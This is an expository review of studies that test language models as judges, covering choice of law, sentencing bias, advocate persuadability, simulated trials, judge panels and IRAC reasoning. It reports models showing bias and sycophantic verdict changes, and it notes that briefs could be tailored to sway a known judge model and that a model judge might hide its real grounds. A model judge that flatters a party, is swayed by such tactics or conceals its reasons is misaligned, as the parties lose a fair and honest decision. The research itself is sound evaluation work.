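The car accident case is closer to a judge's everyday work. The plaintiff was severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court set her damages for pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law. Klerman and Spamann varied how sympathetic the parties were by changing details such as a party's job (paramedic or drug dealer) and family circumstances.

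Posner and Saran also compared a rule with a standard. A rule, such as Wyoming's, makes the result depend on a definite fact, here the place of the accident, while a standard, such as South Dakota's "most significant relationship", requires a judgment. They gave the complete file to GPT-5 and seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Legally required result | Pattern in the departures |
|---|---|---|
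| GPT-5 | 100% | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | more under the standard |
| GPT-4o | 90% | only under the standard |
| o4-mini | 79% | varied with the place of the accident |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | more under the standard |
| Federal judges | 52% | more under the standard |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | varied with the place of the accident |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | only under the rule |

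The judges reached the required result in 10 of 13 decisions under Wyoming's rule (77%) and 22 of 48 under South Dakota's standard (46%). The difference is not statistically significant in a simple comparison of the rates, but it is just significant in a regression. If South Dakota's standard allows more than one lawful answer, it is fairer to compare the judges with GPT-5 under Wyoming's rule. The gap there is 23 percentage points, compared with 48 across both states, but it is based on only 13 judges.

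Neither the judges nor any of the models significantly favoured the more sympathetic party. The judges did seem to avoid the cap on damages, applying it in 31% of their cases when the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, a moral view that does not depend on liking the plaintiff. The shortfall was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, which fits the idea that a vague test makes it easier for a judge to justify what seems fair, but the sample is too small to confirm this.

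GPT-4o and both Llama models also tended to avoid the cap. In 21 runs, GPT-4o applied Nebraska law when South Dakota's standard pointed to Kansas law, and in 7 of them it mentioned that Nebraska has no cap. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned this.

Many departures from the expected result came from a mistake about where the parties lived. The driver moved to another state after the accident, but the standard depends on where the parties lived when it happened. Of the 26 judges who missed the expected result in South Dakota, 14 wrongly reasoned that the parties did not share a home state. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 errors.

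### Irrelevant details in criminal sentencing

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked models for the length of a prison sentence in months, whereas the two experiments above offered a choice between two outcomes. They tested 16 models on JudiFair, a dataset built from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. For each judgment, they wrote versions that differ in a single statement, such as whether the defendant is male, female or non-binary. They varied 65 characteristics with 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 case files.

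The characteristics include the sex, ethnicity, wealth, religion and sexual orientation of the defendant and the victim. Many of the same details vary for the defence lawyer, the prosecutor and the judge. Other characteristics concern procedure, such as the level of the court or whether it broadcast the trial online. Hu and colleagues left out crimes for which a characteristic matters in law, as a defendant's occupation does in bribery. They told the model that it was a judge proficient in Chinese law and had to return the crime, the verdict and the sentence without any explanation, so it wrote no reasoning before sentencing.

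Hu and colleagues use three measures. The first, inconsistency, is the share of judgments for which the model's output changes when one characteristic changes, averaged over all characteristics:

Inconsistency = Σ(wₗ × pₗ) / Σwₗ

Here pₗ is the share of judgments whose output changes with characteristic l, and wₗ is the number of usable judgments for l. This measure differs from consistency in the usual sense because the case file itself changes, so a different sentence may be a response to the new detail or only chance. Inconsistency ranged from 7.5% for GLM-4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B at temperature 0, and from 28% to 84% at temperature 1, so chance evidently accounts for much of it.

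The second measure, bias, isolates shifts in a particular direction. Hu and colleagues fit a regression for each characteristic:

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α × characteristic + case effect + error

The case effect absorbs everything specific to one judgment, so the regression compares versions of the same case. The coefficient α is approximately the proportional change in the sentence. For example, a value of 0.108 means a sentence about 11% longer. Some of the many tests will look significant by luck, so the study also checks whether each model has more significant results than chance would produce. At a 10% threshold, 96 tests would produce about ten significant results by chance. The models had between 12 (LFM 40B) and 39 (Phi-4), and 14 of the 15 models tested at a temperature of 0 had significantly more than expected by chance.

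The third, imbalanced inaccuracy, occurs when a model's prison sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. Suppose a real court would give men and women 150 months for the same crime, and a model gives men 100 and women 200. The model is biased against women, but it is 50 months off for both groups, so its inaccuracy is balanced. If it gave men 150 months and women 200, it would be biased against women and also less accurate for them. At least 13 of the 15 models showed significant imbalance at a temperature of 0.

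This third measure is the hardest to interpret. The real sentence was given to the original defendant, and it may reflect a court's bias. The models were also poor at predicting sentences in general, with an average error of about 65 months. The average percentage error was 219%. A prediction that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so many of the predicted sentences were far too long.

The next table shows some of the regression coefficients as percentage changes in the sentence, for four models at a temperature of 0. "None" means no significant effect at the 10% threshold.

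| Change in the file | GLM-4 | GLM-4 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant female, not male | −3% | +6% | +11% | −3% |
| Defendant from an ethnic minority, not Han | +2% | −9% | −12% | none |
| Defendant penniless, not with a million yuan saved | −5% | −11% | −5% | −6% |
| Judge penniless, not with a million yuan saved | +7% | +6% | +12% | +9% |
| High court, not primary court | +7% | +3% | +3% | +7% |
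| Pre-trial restrictions on the defendant's liberty | +6% | none | none | +9% |

An 11% shift in a five-year sentence is between six and seven months. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts and that models generally treat women more leniently. But in their detailed results, at least four models gave women longer sentences, and the effect of gender went in opposite directions in GLM-4 and GLM-4 Flash, which come from the same developer. The defendant's wealth had a more consistent effect, which was significant in most models.

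Some of the procedural effects may come from the many judgments a model was trained on. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so the model may have learned to associate them with longer sentences. That association is reasonable for predicting sentences in general, but using it to decide a sentence is unfair here because the crime is the same in every version of the case.

The effect of the judge's savings is harder to explain and also varies in direction. Describing the judge as penniless lengthened sentences in all four models in the table but shortened them by 5% to 6% in Llama 3.1 8B and Nova Micro. Real judgments don't normally describe the judge's finances, so a model may treat such a statement as relevant simply because it is included. Hu and colleagues also told the model to give priority to the inserted statement where it conflicted with the facts of the case. The effects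 could therefore be smaller in realistic case files.

Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately had a larger number of significant biases, while more erratic models had fewer. Raising the temperature to 1 also reduced the number. These results don't show that randomness makes a judge fairer, because random variation makes a consistent bias harder to detect, and erratic sentences still affect defendants.

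Hu and colleagues found no link between release date and bias, but they tested only models released between January 2024 and January 2025. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for two biases known from people: the halo effect, in which a party's prestige influences judgments of guilt or punishment, and the virtuous victim effect, in which people credit victims with better character because they are victims. It reports that the models were modestly fairer than people, but showed an elevated virtuous victim effect and differed markedly from one another and between runs. Newer models therefore still show such biases, though this experiment covers far fewer characteristics than JudiFair.

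### Does discretion let irrelevant details in?

One model can ignore a defendant's remorse while another lengthens a sentence because the judge is poor. This may be because some decisions leave more discretion than others. Under Wyoming's rule, the file contains both the rule and the fact that triggers it, so one answer should be far more probable than the other. An irrelevant detail may change the probabilities slightly without changing the verdict. A prison sentence usually has to fall within a range, but no formula fixes the exact number of months. If several numbers are about equally probable, the same slight change can alter the sentence.

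Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-4o departed from the law only under South Dakota's standard, often taking the cap into account. In the war crimes appeal, sympathy affected the newer models' decisions mainly when the precedent favoured reversing. Posner and Saran suggest that the outcome was less certain in those cases because the precedent conflicted with a tendency to affirm.

Discretion may make room for irrelevant details, but it does not ensure that they have an effect. South Dakota's standard left room for discretion, yet no model significantly favoured the sympathetic party there. Llama 4 Scout's behaviour is especially hard to explain. It reached the required result only half the time, so the law did not firmly determine its verdicts, and yet it did not respond to sympathy in the car accident case as it had in the war crimes appeal.

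The contrast may also come from how the researchers measured outcomes. A prison sentence measured in months can show a 3% shift, while a choice between two outcomes shows an influence only when it changes the verdict. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o was run 50 times for each defendant. At its affirmance rates, a difference had to reach roughly 13 percentage points to be significant, so a small sympathy effect could have gone unnoticed. Hu and colleagues could compare up to 1,100 judgments for each characteristic. They also used different models and a different legal system, and did not let the models explain their judgments in writing.

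A better test would compare crimes within JudiFair that carry a narrow range of sentences with crimes that carry a wide one. If discretion is the cause, the same inserted statement should change sentences by a smaller percentage where the range is narrow.

### The dispute over formalism

GPT-5 applied the expected law in every run of the car accident case, but legal scholars disagree about whether a good judge would do the same. Formalists argue that people can plan around the law only if judges apply it as written, and that judges who depart from it make law without authority. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York that supports this view. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that a statistical model could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime, partly because many judges also considered the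 seriousness of the charge.

Realists reply that written law is always incomplete and sometimes produces results nobody wants. Judges who bend it in such cases help keep the public's confidence in the courts. Judges also differ in experience and philosophy, and Posner and Saran doubt that a single model could reproduce that variety.

Many readers told Posner and Saran that GPT-4o was a better judge than the professional judges. Posner and Saran reply that GPT-4o decided like the law students, so anyone who ranks it above the judges must also rank the students above them. But students could be better at applying one precedent to one question within an hour and still be worse at the rest of a judge's work, such as running a trial or assessing witnesses.

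The car accident case gives each side some support. More than half of the judges who missed the expected result in South Dakota were mistaken about where the parties lived, which is hard to defend as wise discretion. Their apparent dislike of the cap is easier to defend. Klerman and Spamann ran the experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap for violating the right to a jury trial. Posner and Saran count 14 state supreme courts that have rejected such caps.

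However, the Kansas court gave its reasons openly, so lawyers and legislators could challenge them. They can't do that when a trial judge avoids a cap by choosing another state's law without mentioning the cap. An AI judge trained to imitate such decisions would also hide its reasons. Posner and Saran think a democracy would be unlikely to accept a judge that decided on one set of grounds and wrote down another. But they can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes that only require applying rules mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results.

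In a simulated society, the researcher chooses between the two views when writing the role instruction. Wang and colleagues chose strict formalism for their company town, which makes sense if the aim is to observe the effects of the legal code. The drawback is that the simulated judge applies a badly drafted article in full until the legislator changes it, whereas a real judge might have softened it in the first case.

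## Opposing advocates, trial stages and panels of judges

In the experiments on precedent and sympathy, each judge agent decided from a written file. In an ordinary lawsuit, the judge also hears opposing lawyers and may sit on a panel. Researchers have added advocates, hearings and panels to their simulations. These additions may bring the verdict closer to the law, but they may also make it depend on new factors, such as the lawyers' skill.

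### How much the advocate matters

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measures how much a judge agent's decision depends on who argues each side. The study used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in which at least one judge had dissented. A dissent means that competent lawyers disagreed about the right answer.

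GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, for a total of 1,200 arguments. For each trial, the researchers drew a case and one argument per side at random, always from two different advocates. The judge read the facts, the legal question and the two arguments, reasoned step by step and named the winner. The experiment had about 24,000 trials and 20 judges, some of which were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning.

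Each advocate argued for either side at random, so a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. Pairwise persuadability measures the departure from half:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins against each other and n is the number of trials between them. The result runs from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Population persuadability combines all the pairs, with N as the total number of trials:

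p_pop = Σ|m₁ − m₂| / 2N

Suppose three advocates, A, B and C, face each other in 100 trials per pair. A beats B 75 to 25, A beats C 60 to 40, and B and C win 50 each. The pairwise values, which are the stronger advocate's win rate minus 0.5, are 0.25, 0.10 and 0. The population value is (50 + 20 + 0) / 600, or about 0.12, so the stronger advocate in a pair wins about 62% of the time on average.

The formula doesn't account for which advocate is ahead, so chance alone produces a positive score. With 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average. The study's lowest score, 0.08, is therefore closer to no effect than it looks.

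All 20 judges were significantly persuadable. Population scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of trials on average. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of trials. The table lists eight of the judges, and its last two columns show results from two follow-up tests.

| Judge model | Population persuadability | Stronger advocate's wins, most lopsided pair | Winner changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after an argument for the other side only |
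|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.103 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.108 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 0.110 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.185 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.195 | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 0.201 | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| Magistral Small | 0.109 | 72% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

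Neither model size nor the amount of reasoning had a consistent effect on persuadability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less persuadable than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but Qwen3-8B was less persuadable than the larger Qwen3-32B. More reasoning went with lower persuadability in five of six comparisons among the large commercial models, but the pattern was reversed among the small ones. Only one of all these differences was statistically significant.

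### When low persuadability is a weakness

The least persuadable judge in the study was GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning, although one would expect such a small model to be easily persuaded. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to the presence of two advocates. To side with the stronger argument, a judge must recognise which one is stronger. A judge that cannot do this decides more or less at random, so its low persuadability score looks like resistance to persuasion.

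They tested this explanation by removing one advocate. Each judge first decided a case without arguments, then decided it again in a fresh prompt that included a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The large commercial models changed their verdict in 7% to 19% of trials, while GPT-5 nano did so in 82%. GPT-5 nano's low score with two advocates therefore did not come from firm verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts do seem to have been firm, since it significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, regardless of which models argued.

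Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments had similar results. GPT-5 nano named a different winner in 58% of trials, about as often as a coin toss would. Some of these changes come from chance variation between runs, not from the order. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in 11% of trials, but it also departed from its usual verdict in 8% of runs when it had no arguments to read. Two runs of a model that varies this much could disagree up to 15% of the time, so the 11% is not clear evidence that order matters. Most of the other judges changed their verdicts too often for chance variation to explain.

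In a second version of the one-sided test, the judge saw its own earlier decision in the conversation before reading the opposing argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of trials, up from 11% in the first version, while GPT-5.1 did so slightly less often than before. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency, learned in training, to agree with the user. With two opposing advocates, there is no single user to agree with, but the problem could return if the judge announces a provisional view and one party then protests.

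### What persuades a judge agent

An advocate may win by raising a better legal point or by presenting the same point more attractively, but only a better point can improve the decision. To separate these effects, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o argue against itself, giving one side a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had used, and did the same with GPT-5.1. Across four judges, the side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, and because the four judges heard the same two advocates, the eight wins are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be. Legal content appears to have some effect on verdicts, though a small one.

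In 34 of 40 comparisons, the judges were also less persuadable in Irish cases than in American ones. Models contain more information about American law than Irish law, so Suttle and Lillis take this as a further hint that the judges respond to legal substance. But each country had only five cases, so the particular disputes could explain the difference.

Two law graduates partly agreed with the judge models' ranking of the advocates. They compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the models did. The models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so their choices are a weak standard for deciding which arguments deserved to win.

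The number of points an advocate makes seems to sway some judges. Qwen3-8B with reasoning sided with the advocate who made more points in 59% of trials, while Gemini 3 Pro with little reasoning did so in 43%. A party that knew which model would decide its case could add weak points to its brief for Qwen3-8B or cut them for Gemini 3 Pro.

### How persuadable a judge should be

Fair procedure requires a judge to hear both sides, and a hearing is pointless if nothing said in it could change the result. But a judge who follows the better speaker rules for whoever can afford the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis do not set a correct level of influence for advocates between these extremes. They regard how much influence a justice system should allow skilful advocates, and how it should treat people who argue badly, as political questions.

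How persuadable a judge should be also depends on the case. In a split appeal, either result is defensible, so a judge that moves towards the better argument has not necessarily made a mistake. In the company town, persuadability should be close to zero when a labourer is paid half a unit below the minimum wage, because the labourer should win however well the company argues. Suttle and Lillis tested only hard questions, so their scores do not measure how often a skilled advocate can win a case that the law requires them to lose. They also did not give the same arguments to real judges, who might be more or less persuadable than Claude.

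*AgentCourt* gives a small example of unequal advocates. Its lawyer agents argue 1,000 simulated civil cases and after each one add to their notes on statutes, earlier cases and debating tactics. The judge agent keeps no such notes and does not change. On 124 multiple-choice questions about courtroom exchanges, the trained lawyer scored 64.5% and the same model without training scored 52.4%.

The trained lawyer then argued each side of one contract dispute against an untrained opponent. The judge awarded about $27,500 when the trained lawyer represented the plaintiff, and rejected every claim when it represented the defendant. *AgentCourt* presents this as proof of the lawyer's versatility, but the judge also decided the same dispute both ways. A highly persuadable judge would do that, though with only one dispute, the reversal could be chance.

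### Adding the stages of a trial

Trial simulations add more than two short arguments. The simplest of the three considered here comes from He, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *AgentsCourt*. They used 420 Chinese judgments, divided equally among criminal, civil and administrative cases. The simulation has three main steps:

1. A judge agent opens the hearing with the facts, and agents for the two sides argue, starting from the parties' real statements.
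2. An assistant agent searches the internet and a library of 6.5 million precedents for the closest case and the relevant legal articles.
3. The judge writes a preliminary judgment from the facts and the debate, then revises it in light of what the assistant found.

GPT-3.5 plays every role in the full system. At first instance, the system gave the correct prison term in 33.7% of criminal cases, compared with 25.3% for GPT-3.5 alone and 28.7% for the stronger GPT-4 alone. On appeal, the figures were 20.0% for the system and 16.6% for GPT-3.5 alone. The system also cited the right legal articles more often, but it scored only 0.20 out of 1 for this at first instance.

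Zhang and colleagues follow Chinese criminal procedure much more closely in SimCourt. They took 200 cases, five for each of 40 common charges, and had DeepSeek-V3 play the judge, prosecutor, defence attorney, defendant and stenographer. The judge first verifies the defendant's identity and explains their rights. The prosecutor and the attorney then question the defendant, present and challenge the evidence, and debate the charge and the sentence. After the defendant's final statement, the judge gives judgment.

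Each agent except the stenographer prepares a strategy before the trial, using retrieved laws and similar cases. The judge's strategy sets out what to investigate. After each stage, the agents revise their strategies and summarise what happened for later use.

The civil simulation by Chen and colleagues has a similar sequence of stages. On 100 cases, and with three models as judge, they compared the simulated trial with a judge that wrote its judgment directly from the case facts.

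The next table compares verdicts with and without the trial. For AgentsCourt and SimCourt, the verdicts without a trial come from runs in which the researchers switched off the simulated hearing. For the civil court, they come from the judge that read only the facts.

| Simulation | Measure | Without the trial | With the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentsCourt | Correct prison term | 30.0% | 33.7% |
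| AgentsCourt | Correct fine | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| SimCourt | Prison term in the right statutory range | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| SimCourt | Average error in the prison term | 41% | 35% |
| SimCourt | Correct on whether to grant probation | 50.5% | 73.0% |
| SimCourt | Correct on whether to impose a fine | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Civil court, Kimi as judge | Overall score | 5.11 | 5.19 |
| Civil court, DeepSeek as judge | Overall score | 4.68 | 5.03 |
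| Civil court, GLM as judge | Overall score | 4.98 | 5.31 |

The trial does better in every row, but several of the gains are tiny. The AgentsCourt percentages are consistent with a set of 80 first-instance criminal cases. If that is the right number, the debate added three correct prison terms and three correct fines. In SimCourt, the trial put two more of the 200 sentences in the right range.

SimCourt's gains on probation and fines are too large to dismiss in this way. Without the trial, the judge was right about probation only half the time, no better than chance. The trial may help because a defence attorney asks for probation, so the judge has to consider it. If so, a one-line instruction to consider probation might achieve much of the same effect with far less computation.

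A debate can also make the judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues ran AgentsCourt with DeepSeek-V3 on their own cases, and its prison terms were off by 60% on average, compared with 45% for DeepSeek-V3 without a simulation. They suggest that too little interaction between unprofessional agents can confuse the judge. AgentsCourt was a rival to their own system, so they may not have found its best settings.

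### Which part of the trial helps

These researchers' ablations removed larger or different components, but none removed a single stage, such as the debate or the questioning of the defendant, from an otherwise complete trial with several stages. In AgentsCourt, He and colleagues found that the library of laws and precedents mattered more than the debate for citing the right articles and getting the charge right. The debate mattered slightly more for prison terms and fines, which under Chinese law can depend on how the defendant behaves in court.

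When Zhang and colleagues removed the agents' strategies from SimCourt, accuracy on fines fell from 83.5% to 67.5%, about as low as without any trial. Removing the memory left it at 83.0%. The trial therefore improved accuracy on fines only when the agents had prepared strategies. Those strategies incorporate retrieved laws and similar cases, so accuracy may have fallen simply because the judge no longer had that material.

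The civil simulation has a similar problem. The trial judge could search the statutes and had the parties' claims and evidence, so the two conditions differed in more than the staged trial, which Chen and colleagues describe as the main difference. On a subset of 30 cases, switching off the statute search lowered the score from 5.47 to 5.09. That loss is much larger than the 0.08 that the Kimi judge gained from the whole trial on the full 100 cases, so the statute search could account for the entire gain.

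The trial also introduced new sources of error, because the judge's final decision depended on details of the procedure that have no bearing on who is right. The score fell to between 5.00 and 5.07 when a weaker model wrote the summaries between stages, and to 5.09 when the order of the evidence was changed.

Chen and colleagues also varied the advocates. A stronger plaintiff raised the score to 5.82 and a stronger defendant lowered it to 4.91. The researchers suggest that a plaintiff who argues clearly helps the judge understand the claims and remedies. Another explanation is that the real plaintiffs won most of these cases, at least in part, so anything that pushed the judge towards the plaintiff would bring its verdicts closer to the real ones, whether or not it understood the claims better. The scores are consistent with both explanations because they don't indicate which side won.

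### Who graded the trials

The SimCourt figures in the table needed no grader, because a program can compare a prison term or a fine with the real one. Civil judgments are harder to score, so the researchers used language models. For AgentsCourt, He and colleagues used GPT-4 to count how many points of a civil or administrative judgment matched the real decision. GPT-4 was also one of the systems tested, so a preference for its own writing would have worked against AgentsCourt, which still came first.

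Kimi, the grader in the civil simulation, may give higher scores to its own style of writing, but this bias should largely cancel out where Kimi wrote both judgments being compared, one with the trial and one without. A bias towards longer or better organised judgments would not cancel out, because the staged trial may produce such judgments even when the decision is no better. With the trial, Kimi's judgments scored higher for allocating liability but slightly lower for reaching the right conclusion. Chen and colleagues report no comparison of Kimi's grades with lawyers' grades, so a difference of 0.08 in the total score is very weak evidence of a better verdict.

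Human grading also has problems. Zhang and colleagues asked three legal experts to compare 20 simulated trials with transcripts of the real ones, with neither labelled. The experts preferred the simulated judge overall in 95% of cases and the simulated lawyers in all of them. The published version, *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agents System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claim that the agents outperform real judges and lawyers in many respects.

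However, the real trials were transcribed speech and the simulated ones were polished text, which may have made the simulated trials look more professional. The agents did worst where legality mattered more than fluency. When comparing the lawfulness of questions, the experts preferred the simulated prosecutor in only 40% of cases. In one example, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions, and the simulated judge accepted the defendant's written statement without the checks that the human judge had made.

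### Panels of judges

Serious cases often go before several judges, partly so that one person's bias or mistake does not settle the outcome. *AgentsBench* (2025) simulates a Chinese panel of professional and lay judges. The professional judges focus on legal rules, while the lay judges, who have varied ages, jobs and personalities, consider ethics and the interests of society. Each member first proposes a sentence alone. The panel then discusses the proposals in rounds until the presiding judge, also a language model, finds that the members agree. If they never agree, the presiding judge decides.

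The panels set prison terms in 500 real criminal cases, given the charge and the relevant article of law. With GPT-4, the panel scored 86.33, higher than a single GPT-4 with any of three prompts. The score depends on the logarithm of the error in months, so it is not a percentage of correct prison terms. Increasing the error from one month to three lowers the score slightly more than increasing it from 10 months to 20.

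The panel's greatest advantage was in morality. Three legal professionals judged that 76.2% of its decisions took proper account of ethical and social factors, far more than with the other methods. This is unsurprising, because the lay judges were instructed to discuss these factors. A single model told to reason by legal syllogism scored slightly higher on legality and logic.

*AgentsBench* reports one deliberation in detail, about an official who had taken bribes of 28,900 yuan and defrauded a developer of 300,000 yuan. The presiding judge proposed a sentence of 60 months, the second judge 48 and the lay judge 54. After two rounds they agreed on 54 months, while the real court had imposed 58. The paper presents this as a success for deliberation, but 54 is the average of the three opening proposals, and the presiding judge's first proposal was closer to the real sentence.

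The discussion also introduced an error. The second judge proposed 48 months, writing that the official might have shown some remorse and might be a first offender. One round later, it treated both as fact. The case description mentions a confession but neither remorse nor a clean record. The panel, which is supposed to catch such mistakes, reduced the sentence partly because of them.

### Discussion or repeated sampling?

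A panel of agents uses several times as many model responses as a single judge, so some or all of its advantage could come from combining more answers rather than from the discussion. The obvious control is to ask one model the same question several times and take the majority verdict or the average sentence. *AgentsBench* has no such control, so its gains over a single answer do not show that deliberation helps.

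*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did include one, though its task is much simpler than a lawsuit. Three agents with different expert personas discuss 264 questions. For each question, they read one or more articles of Japan's Civil Code and decide whether a statement about the law is correct. None of the agents represents a party, so the "debate" resembles a panel's deliberation more than a contest between lawyers. In one version they must reach a consensus, and in the other they discuss and then vote.

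| Model | One answer | Majority of three samples | Discussion to consensus | Discussion, then a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

For the first two models, discussion still did better than repeated sampling. For Qwen3-32B, sampling did slightly better than discussion, and for Llama it did much better. Repeated sampling was also a weak control, because at a temperature of 0.1, three samples are usually almost identical and their majority seldom differs from a single answer. The agents had different personas and several rounds, so they produced more text and more variety. A fair test would give the single model as many responses as the panel, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.

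Adding six worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score to 83.5% with a single answer, which reduces the panel's lead from about eight points to five. Telling a single model to follow the IRAC steps did no better than the three samples for any of the four models.

Other results suggest that the number of opinions matters more than the length of the discussion. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose modestly as they increased the number of agents from two to five, but fell as they added rounds of debate. In one example, all three agents at first correctly answered that a creditor holding a pledge over land must pay the land's management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. In the second round, one agent objected that the article of law did not mention contracts, and the other two abandoned the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier research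 suggesting that voting explains much of the improvement attributed to debate.

Discussion did help with some questions that a single answer got wrong every time. One concerned an article that forbids cancelling certain acts in its main clause and makes an exception in its second. The single model considered only the main clause in at least two of its three runs, while the panel's first agent applied the exception and the others agreed. Since the first agent found the answer before any discussion, the personas or a second attempt might have been enough.

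Disagreement among the agents can also be a sign that a verdict is less reliable. In the voting version, the models that Nguyen and colleagues call mid-tier were right about 70% of the time when the agents agreed and 48% when they split, which happened on a quarter of the questions. The researchers propose sending split cases to a human. Overall accuracy works out to about 65%, far below that of the Qwen models in the table, so disagreement may not predict errors in the same way for a stronger panel. Agreement is also a poor reason to skip human review if unanimous panels are wrong about 30% of the time.

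The agents consistently got between 17% and 24% of the questions wrong. Most of these questions required legal knowledge that the supplied articles did not contain. The members of each panel were copies of one model with the same gaps in knowledge, so they tended to give the same wrong answer.

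## Reasoning in fixed steps before the verdict

Advocates and fellow judges give a judge agent more text to consider before it decides. Researchers can also have the judge write out its own reasoning in fixed steps before the verdict. This takes less computation than a simulated trial, but the same set of steps improved some models' legal analysis and made other models' analysis much worse.

### How written steps can change a verdict

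Each token that a model writes depends on all the text before it, so if the reasoning comes first, the probability of a verdict is an average over all the lines of reasoning that the model might write:

P(v | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

Here x is the case, r is one possible piece of reasoning, and v is the verdict. P(r | x) is the chance that the model writes r when given x, and P(v | x, r) is the chance that it then reaches v.

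In a hypothetical dispute, a tenant paid a deposit of 1,000, and the legal code requires the landlord to return it, less the cost of any damage the landlord proves. The landlord kept the whole deposit, submitted an invoice of 200 for a broken door, and claimed without evidence that the tenant had also ruined the carpets. Under this code, the tenant should get back 800.

Suppose the judge agent starts by summarising the evidence, and in 10% of runs it writes that the invoice also covers the carpets. After a correct summary, it awards 800 in 98% of runs. After the wrong summary, it does so in only 5%, because the rest of its analysis builds on the mistake. Its accuracy is then:

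0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.887

The judge is wrong in 11.3% of runs, and misreading the invoice accounts for 9.5 of those percentage points. The model could correct the misreading because the invoice is still in the prompt, but it often continues from what it has already written.

The formula does not imply that writing out the steps helps. The steps would improve accuracy if the same model awarded the right sum 80% of the time when asked for the verdict alone, but if it did so 95% of the time, they would introduce more errors than they prevented.

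The order of the reasons and the verdict also matters. If the verdict comes first, the model draws it from P(v | x) and then writes its reasons from P(r | x, v), so the reasons depend on the verdict and cannot change it, as with the justification field in the company town. The instruction to give reasons might still affect the verdict, because it is part of the prompt. The order matters less for models that reason privately before their visible answer.

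### IRAC and the legal syllogism

By 2022, researchers had shown that language models solved more maths problems if they wrote a chain of thought first. Sometimes the phrase "Let's think step by step" was enough. Legal researchers soon replaced this open instruction with schemes that law students learn. The best known is IRAC, which stands for issue, rule, application and conclusion. In the deposit dispute, it would look like this:

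1. Issue: how much of the deposit must the landlord return?
2. Rule: the landlord must return all of it, less the cost of proven damage.
3. Application: the invoice proves damage of 200, and no evidence supports the claim about the carpets, so the sum is 1,000 − 200.
4. Conclusion: the landlord must return 800.

The judge has to state the rule before applying it, which should make it less likely to deduct money for the carpets just because the landlord complained about them. The scheme helps less if the rule is vague, for example if the code does not distinguish damage from ordinary wear.

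Fangyi Yu and colleagues tried IRAC prompts in 2022, as *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recounts. They tested them on questions from COLIEE, a legal text processing competition, that require a model to decide whether a statement follows from given articles of law. Their prompts gave GPT-3.5 the best results on this task at the time, according to the survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), and did better than further training on the competition's own data. In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (2023), Kang, Qu and colleagues made what they describe as the first empirical assessment of ChatGPT's IRAC analyses. IRAC prompts have not worked as well with every newer model. In the L-MAD experiments on Japan's Civil Code, IRAC steps did no better than taking the majority of three ordinary answers.

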